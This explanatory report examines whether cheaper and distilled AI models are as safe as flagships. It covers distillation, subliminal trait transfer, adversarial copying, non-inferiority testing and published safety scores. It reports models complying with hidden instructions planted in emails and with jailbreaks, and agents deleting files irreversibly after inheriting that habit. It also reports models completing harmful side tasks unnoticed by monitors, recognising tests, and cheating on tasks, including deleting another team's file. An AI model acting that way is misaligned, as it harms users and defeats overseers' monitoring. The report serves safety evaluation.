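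The researchers partly blame the teacher's more careful answers. Another AI model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. A student model can learn to discuss such subjects without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training and reduced the damage to Gemma's safety.

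That result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the reduced set was also smaller and left out the remaining 10% of answers, which belonged to neither group and may have included some of the teacher's own failures. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as training relies more on the teacher (a higher α in the weighted sum above).

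The students also scored 5 to 8 points lower on a test of school mathematics after training on the full set, and removing the boundary answers made little difference. A developer who tries to fix safety with refusals alone may get a safer but less capable model.

### What later safety training can repair

The widely used DeepSeek-R1 family includes six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made in 2025 by using its large reasoning model R1 to train existing Qwen and Llama models. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the original models, the distilled models and versions to which they had added safety training. The table shows the average results for the six models.

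| Result on a Chinese safety benchmark | Before distillation | After distillation | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified correctly | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Risky questions answered responsibly | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful answers | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Three of the measures got slightly worse after distillation, but harmful answers became less common on average. Distillation cut the rate of harmful answers from 15.8% to 7.1% in the smallest model, which specialised in mathematics, but raised it from zero to about 1% in Qwen's general models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A regulator who sees only an average for a whole product line would miss that increase.

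The safety training used about 50,000 examples that combined risky questions with worked reasoning, so that the models would keep the skills they had gained from distillation. On every measure, the average was better after this training than before distillation. The loss in reasoning ability was small. No score on the mathematics, science and programming tests fell by more than about 4 points, and some rose. The examples covered subjects such as discrimination, which the benchmark also tests, so the safety improvement might be smaller on a different set of questions.

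Large providers normally add safety training after distillation, so their small models should be compared with the last column of the table. But providers rarely disclose which teacher they used, what the training data contained or how much safety training followed. Most of the students in these experiments had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and researchers could test them at each stage because the weights were published. Outsiders can test only the finished version of a closed model. These experiments are a reason to run that test, but outsiders can't predict the result from them.

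### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can search training data for harmful content, but the data can still pass on some traits of the model that wrote it. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher model instructed to love a particular animal wrote lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often.

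van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the finding and tried it with people. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Some animals became less popular with the student after training on their own numbers.

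A teacher model can also pass its preferences to a student model through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

Unlike a liking for dolphins, a weakened tendency to refuse is harmful. Konig and colleagues weakened two teacher models' tendency to refuse by varying amounts, collected their answers to 1,000 harmless requests, and trained a student model on each set of answers. These are the attack success rates at selected levels of weakening.

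| Weakening of the teacher | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Llama teacher | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Mild | 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| Moderate | 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| Strong | 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| Strongest | 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

Konig and colleagues measure how much of the damage passed on by dividing the student's increase over the control student by the teacher's increase over its normal state. For the most damaged Qwen teacher, this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all of its refusals. Some of this transfer may not be hidden, because a teacher with weaker refusals may also include fewer warnings in its answers to harmless questions, and a student could learn from that visible difference.

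Habits of action can pass from teacher to student in a similar way. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts readily, then had it write plans for safe tasks that required no deletion. They discarded every plan that mentioned a destructive action and trained student models on the rest. In a simulated system where their commands took effect, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The rate was 11.2% for students of a similar teacher trained to use reversible actions, so about 23 points of the increase came from the first teacher's habit.

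Results varied widely across three training runs of the main experiment. In a simpler test without execution, the students chose a destructive action first in 9%, 38% and 60% of tasks. An AI auditor checked the filtered data and removed one plan out of 1,200, but the students still learned the habit. The filter may have passed on information, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and left a distinctive selection. The students did about as well as the original model on general knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer who looked only at ability scores would not have noticed the habit. Explicit bans on deletion still mostly worked.

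Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. The effect also depended on the instructions that developers place before a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in 13% to 20% under others. Konig's and Dang's teams both used LoRA rather than training all the weights, so this objection applies to their results too.

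Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that LoRA is not necessary, at least in a model with 160 million parameters. They also found transfer between models of different sizes and designs, which earlier work had suggested might be impossible, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, typically by 35 points. Between models of different sizes, 18% did, typically by 2 points.

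A flagship and the small model trained from it usually differ in size, so the weaker result is probably the relevant one for a provider's own line-up. This is uncertain because most experiments, like those in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), used open models and started teacher and student from the same weights. The worst cases also involved teachers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, whereas the risk for a commercial small model is a flaw in the flagship that nobody has noticed. Filtering the training data is not enough to guard against such a flaw, so the developer has to test both the teacher and the finished student.

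Transfer from teacher to student can also make the student safer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a well-behaved teacher corrected a student that had learned harmful behaviour, even when the training data resembled the data that had caused that behaviour.

### Copies made without permission

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of adversarial distillation, saying they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could reach, so limits on individual accounts would have stopped little of it.

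The accusations have since grown. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies that the agencies said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported one case of illicit distillation involving the company's strongest class of models, Fable and Mythos.

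Anthropic says such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It published no tests of the copies and has a commercial interest in the claim, but part of the claim follows from how the safeguards work. Anthropic runs Fable's classifiers itself, so a rival doesn't get them by training on Fable's answers. The refusals trained into Fable itself could carry over only if the rival asked harmful questions and kept the refusals in its training data. According to Anthropic, the three companies mostly asked for reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

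A copy is not necessarily unsafe. The copier starts from a model that may already refuse harmful requests, and can add safety training afterwards. The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation from American models to train R1. R1's measured safety depends heavily on the test. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a 100% attack success rate on 50 harmful prompts, while the averages published by Zhang, Lei and colleagues imply that R1 gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the risky questions in their Chinese benchmark. Neither figure measures the effect of distillation. Measuring it would require comparing versions of R1 trained with and without the American models' answers, and only DeepSeek could supply both.

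## How to test whether a cheaper model is as safe

Outsiders seldom know how a developer trained a small model, so they have to test it alongside the flagship to learn whether it is as safe. They also need a definition of "as safe" that the results could contradict. Medicine's non-inferiority test provides one by checking whether one product is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

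*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial that compared lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin with the usual treatment for children with pneumonia. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the lighter treatment if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed below 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the lighter treatment met that standard.

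### Five properties and a margin for each

A small model can match the flagship on one kind of safety and fall behind on another, so each property needs its own test. Five cover most uses:

- refusing harmful requests
- resisting hidden instructions, which an attacker plants in a web page or document for the model to read
- honesty, including about whether the model finished a task
- staying within authorised limits when the model acts on a user's behalf
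- answering harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test of refusals

The margin should be the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the data, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains. Otherwise, the tester can easily pick a margin that the small model happens to meet. Even a margin that sounds small can allow a large relative increase in failures. If the flagship fails 3% of the time, a margin of 2 points lets the small model fail 5% of the time, which is two-thirds more often. The margin should be smaller for more serious failures.

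The tester should run both models on the same cases, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, and record the exact versions and effort settings. The tester should also try the attacks on a model known to be unsafe. If they rarely work even on that model, a good result for the cheaper model is weak evidence that it is safe.

### How many cases are enough

A perfect score on a safety test doesn't prove that a model never fails. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test, if the trials are independent (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). When a model passes every trial, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% at the same confidence level takes 2,995 trials without a failure,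 more than any of the eight public test suites in the paper contains.

Comparing two models takes more cases than setting a limit for one. If both truly fail at the same rate p, the number needed per model is about

cases = 6.18 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / margin².

The constant 6.18 gives a 5% chance of passing a small model that is less safe by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally safe. With a failure rate of 3% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0582 / 0.0004, or about 900 cases. A margin of 1 percentage point would require about 3,600 cases.

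The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If the models tend to fail on the same cases, the tester needs fewer cases. When half of each model's failures are shared, about 460 are enough.

Here are results for an invented flagship model and an invented small model. The largest plausible gap, in percentage points, is the upper end of the same kind of interval as in the amoxicillin trial.

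| Property | Margin | Flagship failures | Small model failures | Largest plausible gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 2 | 27 of 900 | 32 of 900 | 1.9 | Pass |
| Resisting hidden instructions | 2 | 18 of 900 | 63 of 900 | 6.6 | Fail |
| Honesty | 3 | 90 of 900 | 99 of 900 | 3.4 | Unresolved |
| Staying within limits | 0.5 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1.0 | Unresolved |
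| Answering harmless requests | 2 | 45 of 900 | 27 of 900 | −0.5 | Pass |

One more failure on harmful requests would have pushed the gap above 2 points. On hidden instructions, the small model is clearly worse, because even the smallest plausible gap is 3.4 points. On honesty, the true gap could be anywhere from 1.4 points in the small model's favour to 3.4 points against it, so the tester needs more cases to tell whether the small model is less honest. In *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, four of six comparisons missed a 10-point margin purely because they used only 15 tasks.

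A small model that has to pass all five tests may fail one by bad luck, even if it is as safe as the flagship. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only about a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising the chance on each test to 95% takes about 1,575 cases instead of 900, and brings the chance of passing all five to 77%.

Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variants of each prompt and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten variants of each prompt and a ρ of 0.1, 900 cases give about as much information as 474 independent ones. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

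A low failure rate per attempt may understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7%. The result also depends on how the success rate varies between requests. If the 0.5% is an average over a tenth of requests that succeed 5% of the time and others that never do, 15 attempts will produce at least one success for about 5.4% of requests.

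Comparisons of attack success rates are badly misleading when the number of attempts differs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The study's researchers had scored the best of 392 responses for the first attack and a single response for the second.

### Bare models and finished products

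The tester should run every case on each model twice, once on the bare model and once with the product's filters and other safeguards. The bare test shows how the model responds if an attacker gets past the filters, and the product test shows what customers receive. For a closed model, the provider has to run the bare test or give an evaluator access to the bare model.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the provider of the invented pair adds a filter only to the flagship, cutting the flagship's failures on harmful requests from 27 to 3. The small model still has 32. The gap is now 3.2 points and could plausibly be 4.3, so the small product fails the test even though the bare model passed. The provider can fix this by adding the filter to the cheaper product, which may cost much less than retraining the model.

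A safeguard that works on one model won't necessarily work as well on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested a safeguard that rewrites each request before the model answers it. Successful attacks on Llama 3.1 fell from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral 7B they rose from 50% to 60% (from 10 to 12 of 20 prompts). Twenty prompts are too few to show that the safeguard made Mistral less safe, but the results give no sign that it helped.

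A tester can measure a safeguard's effect by comparing results with and without it, case by case. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) used this design to test a safety layer added to models, and calculated that detecting a fairly small effect required at least 197 risky conversations per model.

### Rate, volume and severity

A failure rate says nothing about how many people use the model or how much damage each failure does. Expected harm is the product of three numbers:

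harm = harmful requests × failure rate × average harm per failure.

Suppose a small model receives twenty times as much traffic as the flagship, with the same share of harmful requests and the same failure rate. It will have twenty times as many incidents, but the risk per request is the same, so it isn't a worse choice for any one customer. Moving existing requests from the flagship to the small model wouldn't add incidents. The total rises only if the low price attracts requests that nobody would otherwise have sent.

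A small model's safety failures can be less severe, because a weaker model may comply with a request to help with an attack but give poor help. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance under attacks that bypass safeguards, compared with 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

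In the next table, the invented small model fails twice as often as the flagship, but each failure does a tenth of the harm.

| | Harmful requests a month | Failure rate | Incidents | Harm per incident | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Small model, equal traffic | 10,000 | 6% | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Small model, twenty times the traffic | 200,000 | 6% | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 |

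With equal traffic, the small model causes a fifth as much harm as the flagship, even though it fails more often. It causes more total harm than the flagship once it receives more than five times as many harmful requests.

The severity figures are the weakest part of this calculation, and they differ by type of harm. A small model can write an abusive message about as well as a large one, so the two models' severity figures for abuse should be close. But a thousand useless answers about attacking a power grid may do no harm, while one expert answer could be disastrous. The tester should therefore calculate each type of harm separately and show how the ranking changes under different severity estimates.

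### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, which biases a comparison if one of the two models being compared does this better. Suppose a flagship model fails 3% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% in ordinary use, while the small model fails 4% of the time in both. The flagship would look safer in the test but be less safe in ordinary use.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested depends on its size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew steadily with size in four families of models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) and found only a weak link. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a tenfold increase in size added about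 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The best model scored 0.71, below the human score of 0.82.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it barely affected open models' answers. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess their responses, and to 12.2% when they told them the situation was real. The models may simply have become more careful because both prompts stressed that the answer mattered.

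*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A tester can reduce the bias from test recognition by building cases from real, anonymised requests and by varying their wording to see whether the gap between the models changes. The provider can also compare the test results with failures found by monitoring actual use.

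### A ranking that changed with the judge

Testers who have thousands of answers to grade usually use another AI model to identify the harmful ones. These judges often disagree with one another. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven of them had an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

Automated judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers to adversarial attacks. The judges did little better than chance, were slightly worse on small models' answers, and sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. They would probably do better on a full set of answers, because the sample contained only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals.

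An error that affects both models equally does less damage than one that affects them differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose both models fail 3% of the time and the judge catches 90% of real failures. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the flagship's safe answers and 4% of the small model's, the measured failure rates are 3.7% and 6.6%. The small model would then fail a test that allows a 2-point difference, even though the two models are equally safe. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of each model's answers, including those the judge passed, to estimate both kinds of error for each model.

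The choice of judge can change which model appears least safe. In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman ran 250 harmful prompts on each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their first judge looked for standard refusal phrases and counted most other answers as successful attacks. It ranked Llama 3.1 as the least safe model, with a failure rate of 40.8%. Their second judge, an AI model that read the beginning of each answer, gave Llama 3.1 the second-lowest failure rate, 18.4%, and ranked Mistral 7B as the least safe, at 62.0%.

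Much of the difference came from punctuation. The simple judge recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. The second judge is probably better, but the researchers had not yet checked it against human labels. The second judge was also Phi-4, one of the seven models in the comparison, so it graded its own answers along with the other models'.

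The study also does not settle whether small models are less safe. Larger models tended to fail less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness, but seven models are too few to rule out an effect. With that sample, only a correlation stronger than about 0.79 would count as significant, and reliably detecting one of 0.64 would take around 18 models. The seven also came from five developers with different training methods. Comparing large and small models from the same developer would much better separate the effect of size from that of the developer.

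### Checking which model answered

These tests are wasted if the seller supplies a different model from the one it advertises. The known cases mostly involve resellers and independent hosts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentProv* that 45.8% of a subset of 24 services from that study failed an identity check.

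Auditors can detect a substituted model by asking it to pick a random number, letter or colour, because different models favour different answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, put five such questions to a service 50 times each and compared the answers with those from a trusted source of the same model. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they examined most closely. However, small changes in settings could trigger a false alarm, and a dishonest seller that recognised the questions could send them to the genuine model.

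Other methods address some of these weaknesses:

| Method | What the auditor compares | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Answers to simple choices | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models | Changed settings cause false alarms |
| Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), *API-TAIL* | How unlikely ordinary answers would be from the claimed model | Caught a seller swapping 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Needs the claimed model's weights |
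| Wang and colleagues | Which of several equivalent software tools the model picks | Caught all 630 substitutions, with 7% false alarms when hosts added instructions | Works only for models that use tools |

Two older text-based tests raised false alarms in 67% and 53% of cases where hosts had added instructions. Mei and colleagues' method needs only 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, but it can fail to distinguish closely related models. In one setting, it almost never detected that a host was serving the previous release.

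Switching models partway through a conversation is also harder to detect because, as *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports, a model can pick up traces of another model's identity from the earlier text. App subscribers have fewer ways to check for a switch than API customers because they can't control the settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a check for them that uses only the reasoning summaries the app displays.

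These methods are less conclusive when the seller is also the developer of a closed model, because the trusted source is then the developer's own API. An auditor can still record the model's typical outputs on the day of the safety test, such as which random numbers it picks, and compare them with later outputs. A clear change would be a reason to repeat the safety test. But asking for a random number would never trigger a fallback like Fable's, so the auditor also needs the provider's record of which model answered each safety case.

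## What published tests show about cheaper models

Providers publish safety scores for both their small models and their flagships, and some outside testers publish their own. When one developer sells two models of the same generation, the cheaper one usually scores a little worse. The gap is large on only a few properties, and on some tests the cheaper model does better. Neither the providers nor the outside testers set in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent, so a narrow gap doesn't establish that two models are equally safe.

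### Pairs from one provider and one generation

Each row of the table compares two models of the same generation from one developer. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models. The last four rows come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Test | Cheaper model | More expensive model | Tester |
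|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that worked within 15 attempts | Haiku 5.5: 7.1% | Opus 5.5: 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Harmful coding requests not refused | Haiku 5.5: 15.7% | Opus 5.5: 19.0% | Anthropic |
| Harmful computer tasks not refused | Haiku 5.5: 17.4% | Opus 5.5: 20.5% | Anthropic |
| Harmful side tasks completed unnoticed, with reasoning hidden | Haiku 5.5: 6% | Opus 5.5: 49% | Anthropic |
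| Unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.6 Luna: 4.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4.1% | OpenAI |
| Unsafe answers about nonviolent wrongdoing | GPT-5.6 Luna: 1.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.3% | OpenAI |
| Chemical weapons attacks that worked in one attempt | GPT-6.2 Sol: 2.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% | Gray Swan |
| Biological weapons attacks that worked in one attempt | GPT-6.2 Sol: 3.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 2.9% | Gray Swan |
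| Runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Runs in which the agent cheated | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | Gray Swan |

The more expensive model did better in all six rows for OpenAI and Google. Several rows test the same pair of models, so they aren't independent. If they were, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. The pattern still suggests that cheaper models have a slight general disadvantage.

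The price gaps in the table vary a great deal. Haiku costs one fortieth as much as Opus. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra and nearly matches it on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). A buyer can therefore infer little from the GPT-6.2 results about GPT-6 Luna, which costs one eightieth as much as Astra.

A buyer considering Luna should start with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), hidden instructions, false statements and deception. On 22 September, after updating some of its alignment tests, OpenAI (2026) added results for Sol and Luna as an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of the same generation. On the updated tests, a buyer should compare Luna with the Astra figures in the appendix instead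 of those in the main text.

### Hidden instructions

Among the safety properties in the table, a small model is at the clearest disadvantage in resisting hidden instructions. For example, an attacker might send an email with concealed text that tells Claude to forward the user's private messages. Anthropic tested this kind of resistance on a benchmark that Gray Swan created with the British and American government institutes for AI security. Attackers with 15 attempts were seven times as likely to succeed against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5.

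Haiku was much more vulnerable when operating a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when it was using software tools and 0.2% when it was coding. Anthropic's advertised uses for Haiku 5.5 include browser use, which can involve similar work. If 200 attackers each made 15 attempts on a Haiku agent operating a computer, and real attacks worked as often as those in the benchmark, about 49 of the attackers would succeed, compared with probably none against a coding agent.

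Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products, so customers may face less risk. Its chart also includes three open-weight models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, that did not attempt the screen-based tasks, the hardest setting for Haiku. Their overall scores are therefore not comparable with Haiku's 7.1%.

On another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 did about as well as the company's most advanced models. Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku. The number of attempts doesn't explain why the two results differ. A success rate of 24.4% over 15 independent attempts is about 1.8% per attempt, at least 18 times the rate in the second test. The benchmark's attacks must be harder for Haiku to resist, and a buyer who saw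 only the second test would have missed the difference between Haiku and Opus.

### Refusing harmful requests

Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, such as requests to write malware, and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, but this difference does not show that Haiku is safer. Anthropic ran each of 61 requests ten times. If all the runs were independent, the largest plausible gap in Opus's favour would be 0.3 percentage points, and Haiku would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. But if a model always gave the same response to the same request, the test would have only 61 independent cases, the gap could be as large as 8 points, and the result would be inconclusive. On harmful computer tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission, Haiku's lead is three or four tasks out of 112.

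The four Claude models rank differently by refusal rate than by price. Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, refused the largest share of harmful coding requests, at 88.5%. Sonnet 5.5 came next at 85.2%, followed by Haiku and then Opus, the second most expensive of the four.

Haiku also helped with 98.9% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted security requests, so its score didn't come from refusing everything that sounded dangerous. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, did worse on both sets, refusing 66.6% of the harmful requests and helping with 88.7% of the permitted ones.

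Anthropic also tested Haiku 5.5 on elections, with 300 harmful requests, such as for help spreading false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate ones. Haiku responded safely to every harmful request, though by the rule of three its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 1%. It refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. When another AI model tried over several messages to get it to break the rules, Haiku responded appropriately throughout 99% of conversations through the API and 98% in the Claude app. No other recent model that Anthropic tested did better.

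OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 also show small gaps in percentage points, but these can be large in relative terms. Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, gave unsafe answers about nonviolent wrongdoing more than three times as often as Sol, the flagship. If OpenAI had run 1,000 cases on each model, Luna would have failed ten and Sol three, a difference that chance could only just explain. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the product's lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and its ability tests at the highest, so the safety scores may not hold for subscribers who choose a higher setting.

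### An earlier small model with good scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 shows that a small model can match larger ones in handling ordinary harmful requests. Haiku 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.38% of them, compared with 99.29% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. It refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the same share as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also found that Haiku 4.5 compared favourably with both larger models on many measures of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended.

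The card includes some exceptions. Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave general information in response to harmful questions about biological and radiological weapons. Anthropic also asked it for arguments on opposite sides of political issues. Its paired answers were substantially uneven 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5, and they were less even-handed when Haiku reasoned at length before answering.

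Haiku 4.5 did far worse on the hidden-instruction benchmark that Anthropic used in 2026, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time. A buyer who chose Haiku 4.5 for its refusal scores and then let it read strangers' emails would have taken a serious risk. The result does not show that the model's small size was the cause, since larger models of that generation may have been easy to attack too.

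### Honesty and hidden actions

Anthropic publishes honesty results for Sonnet 5.5 in its Transparency Hub, where the summary of Haiku 5.5 covers elections and agents instead. Sonnet costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and the two had mixed results:

| Test | Sonnet 5.5 compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Eight kinds of misleading behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions | Worse on most of them |
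| Factual questions without access to the internet | Worse |
| Keeping to what it believes under pressure | Better |
| Using an answer it found without telling the user | Slightly better |
| Admitting to hidden changes in its code | About the same: it mentioned them 96.2% of the time |

The factual questions test knowledge as well as honesty. A model that has less knowledge has more occasions to guess, so it can make more false statements even if it is just as likely to respond that it doesn't have the answer. Sonnet 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Sonnet 5, the model it replaced, but also gave slightly more wrong answers.

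Sonnet and Opus are also close in ability, scoring 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's combined index, so their honesty results are weak evidence of how honest a much smaller model would be. A buyer who needs an honest model for high-volume work should run the honesty test on Haiku separately.

A small model can also be safer because it is less able to do harm. Anthropic gave its models an ordinary job and tested whether they could also do something harmful, such as installing a back door in a computer system, without an automated monitor detecting it. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning. When it could not, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 also succeeded less often than Opus, but more often than the older Sonnet 5.

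Anthropic says Haiku's rate was low because the model often declined to try and because the monitor caught most of its attempts. Declining to try would be reassuring in any model, but being easy to catch protects users only until a more skilful model takes over the job, perhaps when the provider updates the small model under the same name.

### Cheating on tasks

An agent cheats, as the term is used here, when it reaches its goal by a shortcut that the task doesn't allow. Researchers also call this reward hacking. Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

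Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, which costs twice as much. Opus 5.5 gives a rough guide to the uncertainty. It cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the uncertainty for the Gemini models grows with their cheating rates in the usual way, the gap of 10.6 points between Hydrogen and Neon has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is probably real. However, another Gemini 4 model cheated in 19.5% of runs, so Neon may be unusually good for its generation. The small Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, about eight times Neon's rate, but it belongs to the previous generation, which may account for part of the difference.

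The results for Claude suggest that a model's generation affects how often it cheats more than its tier does. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 and also cheated in 4.1% of runs. Differences between developers are large too. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated less than Neon, although it costs a third less per token.

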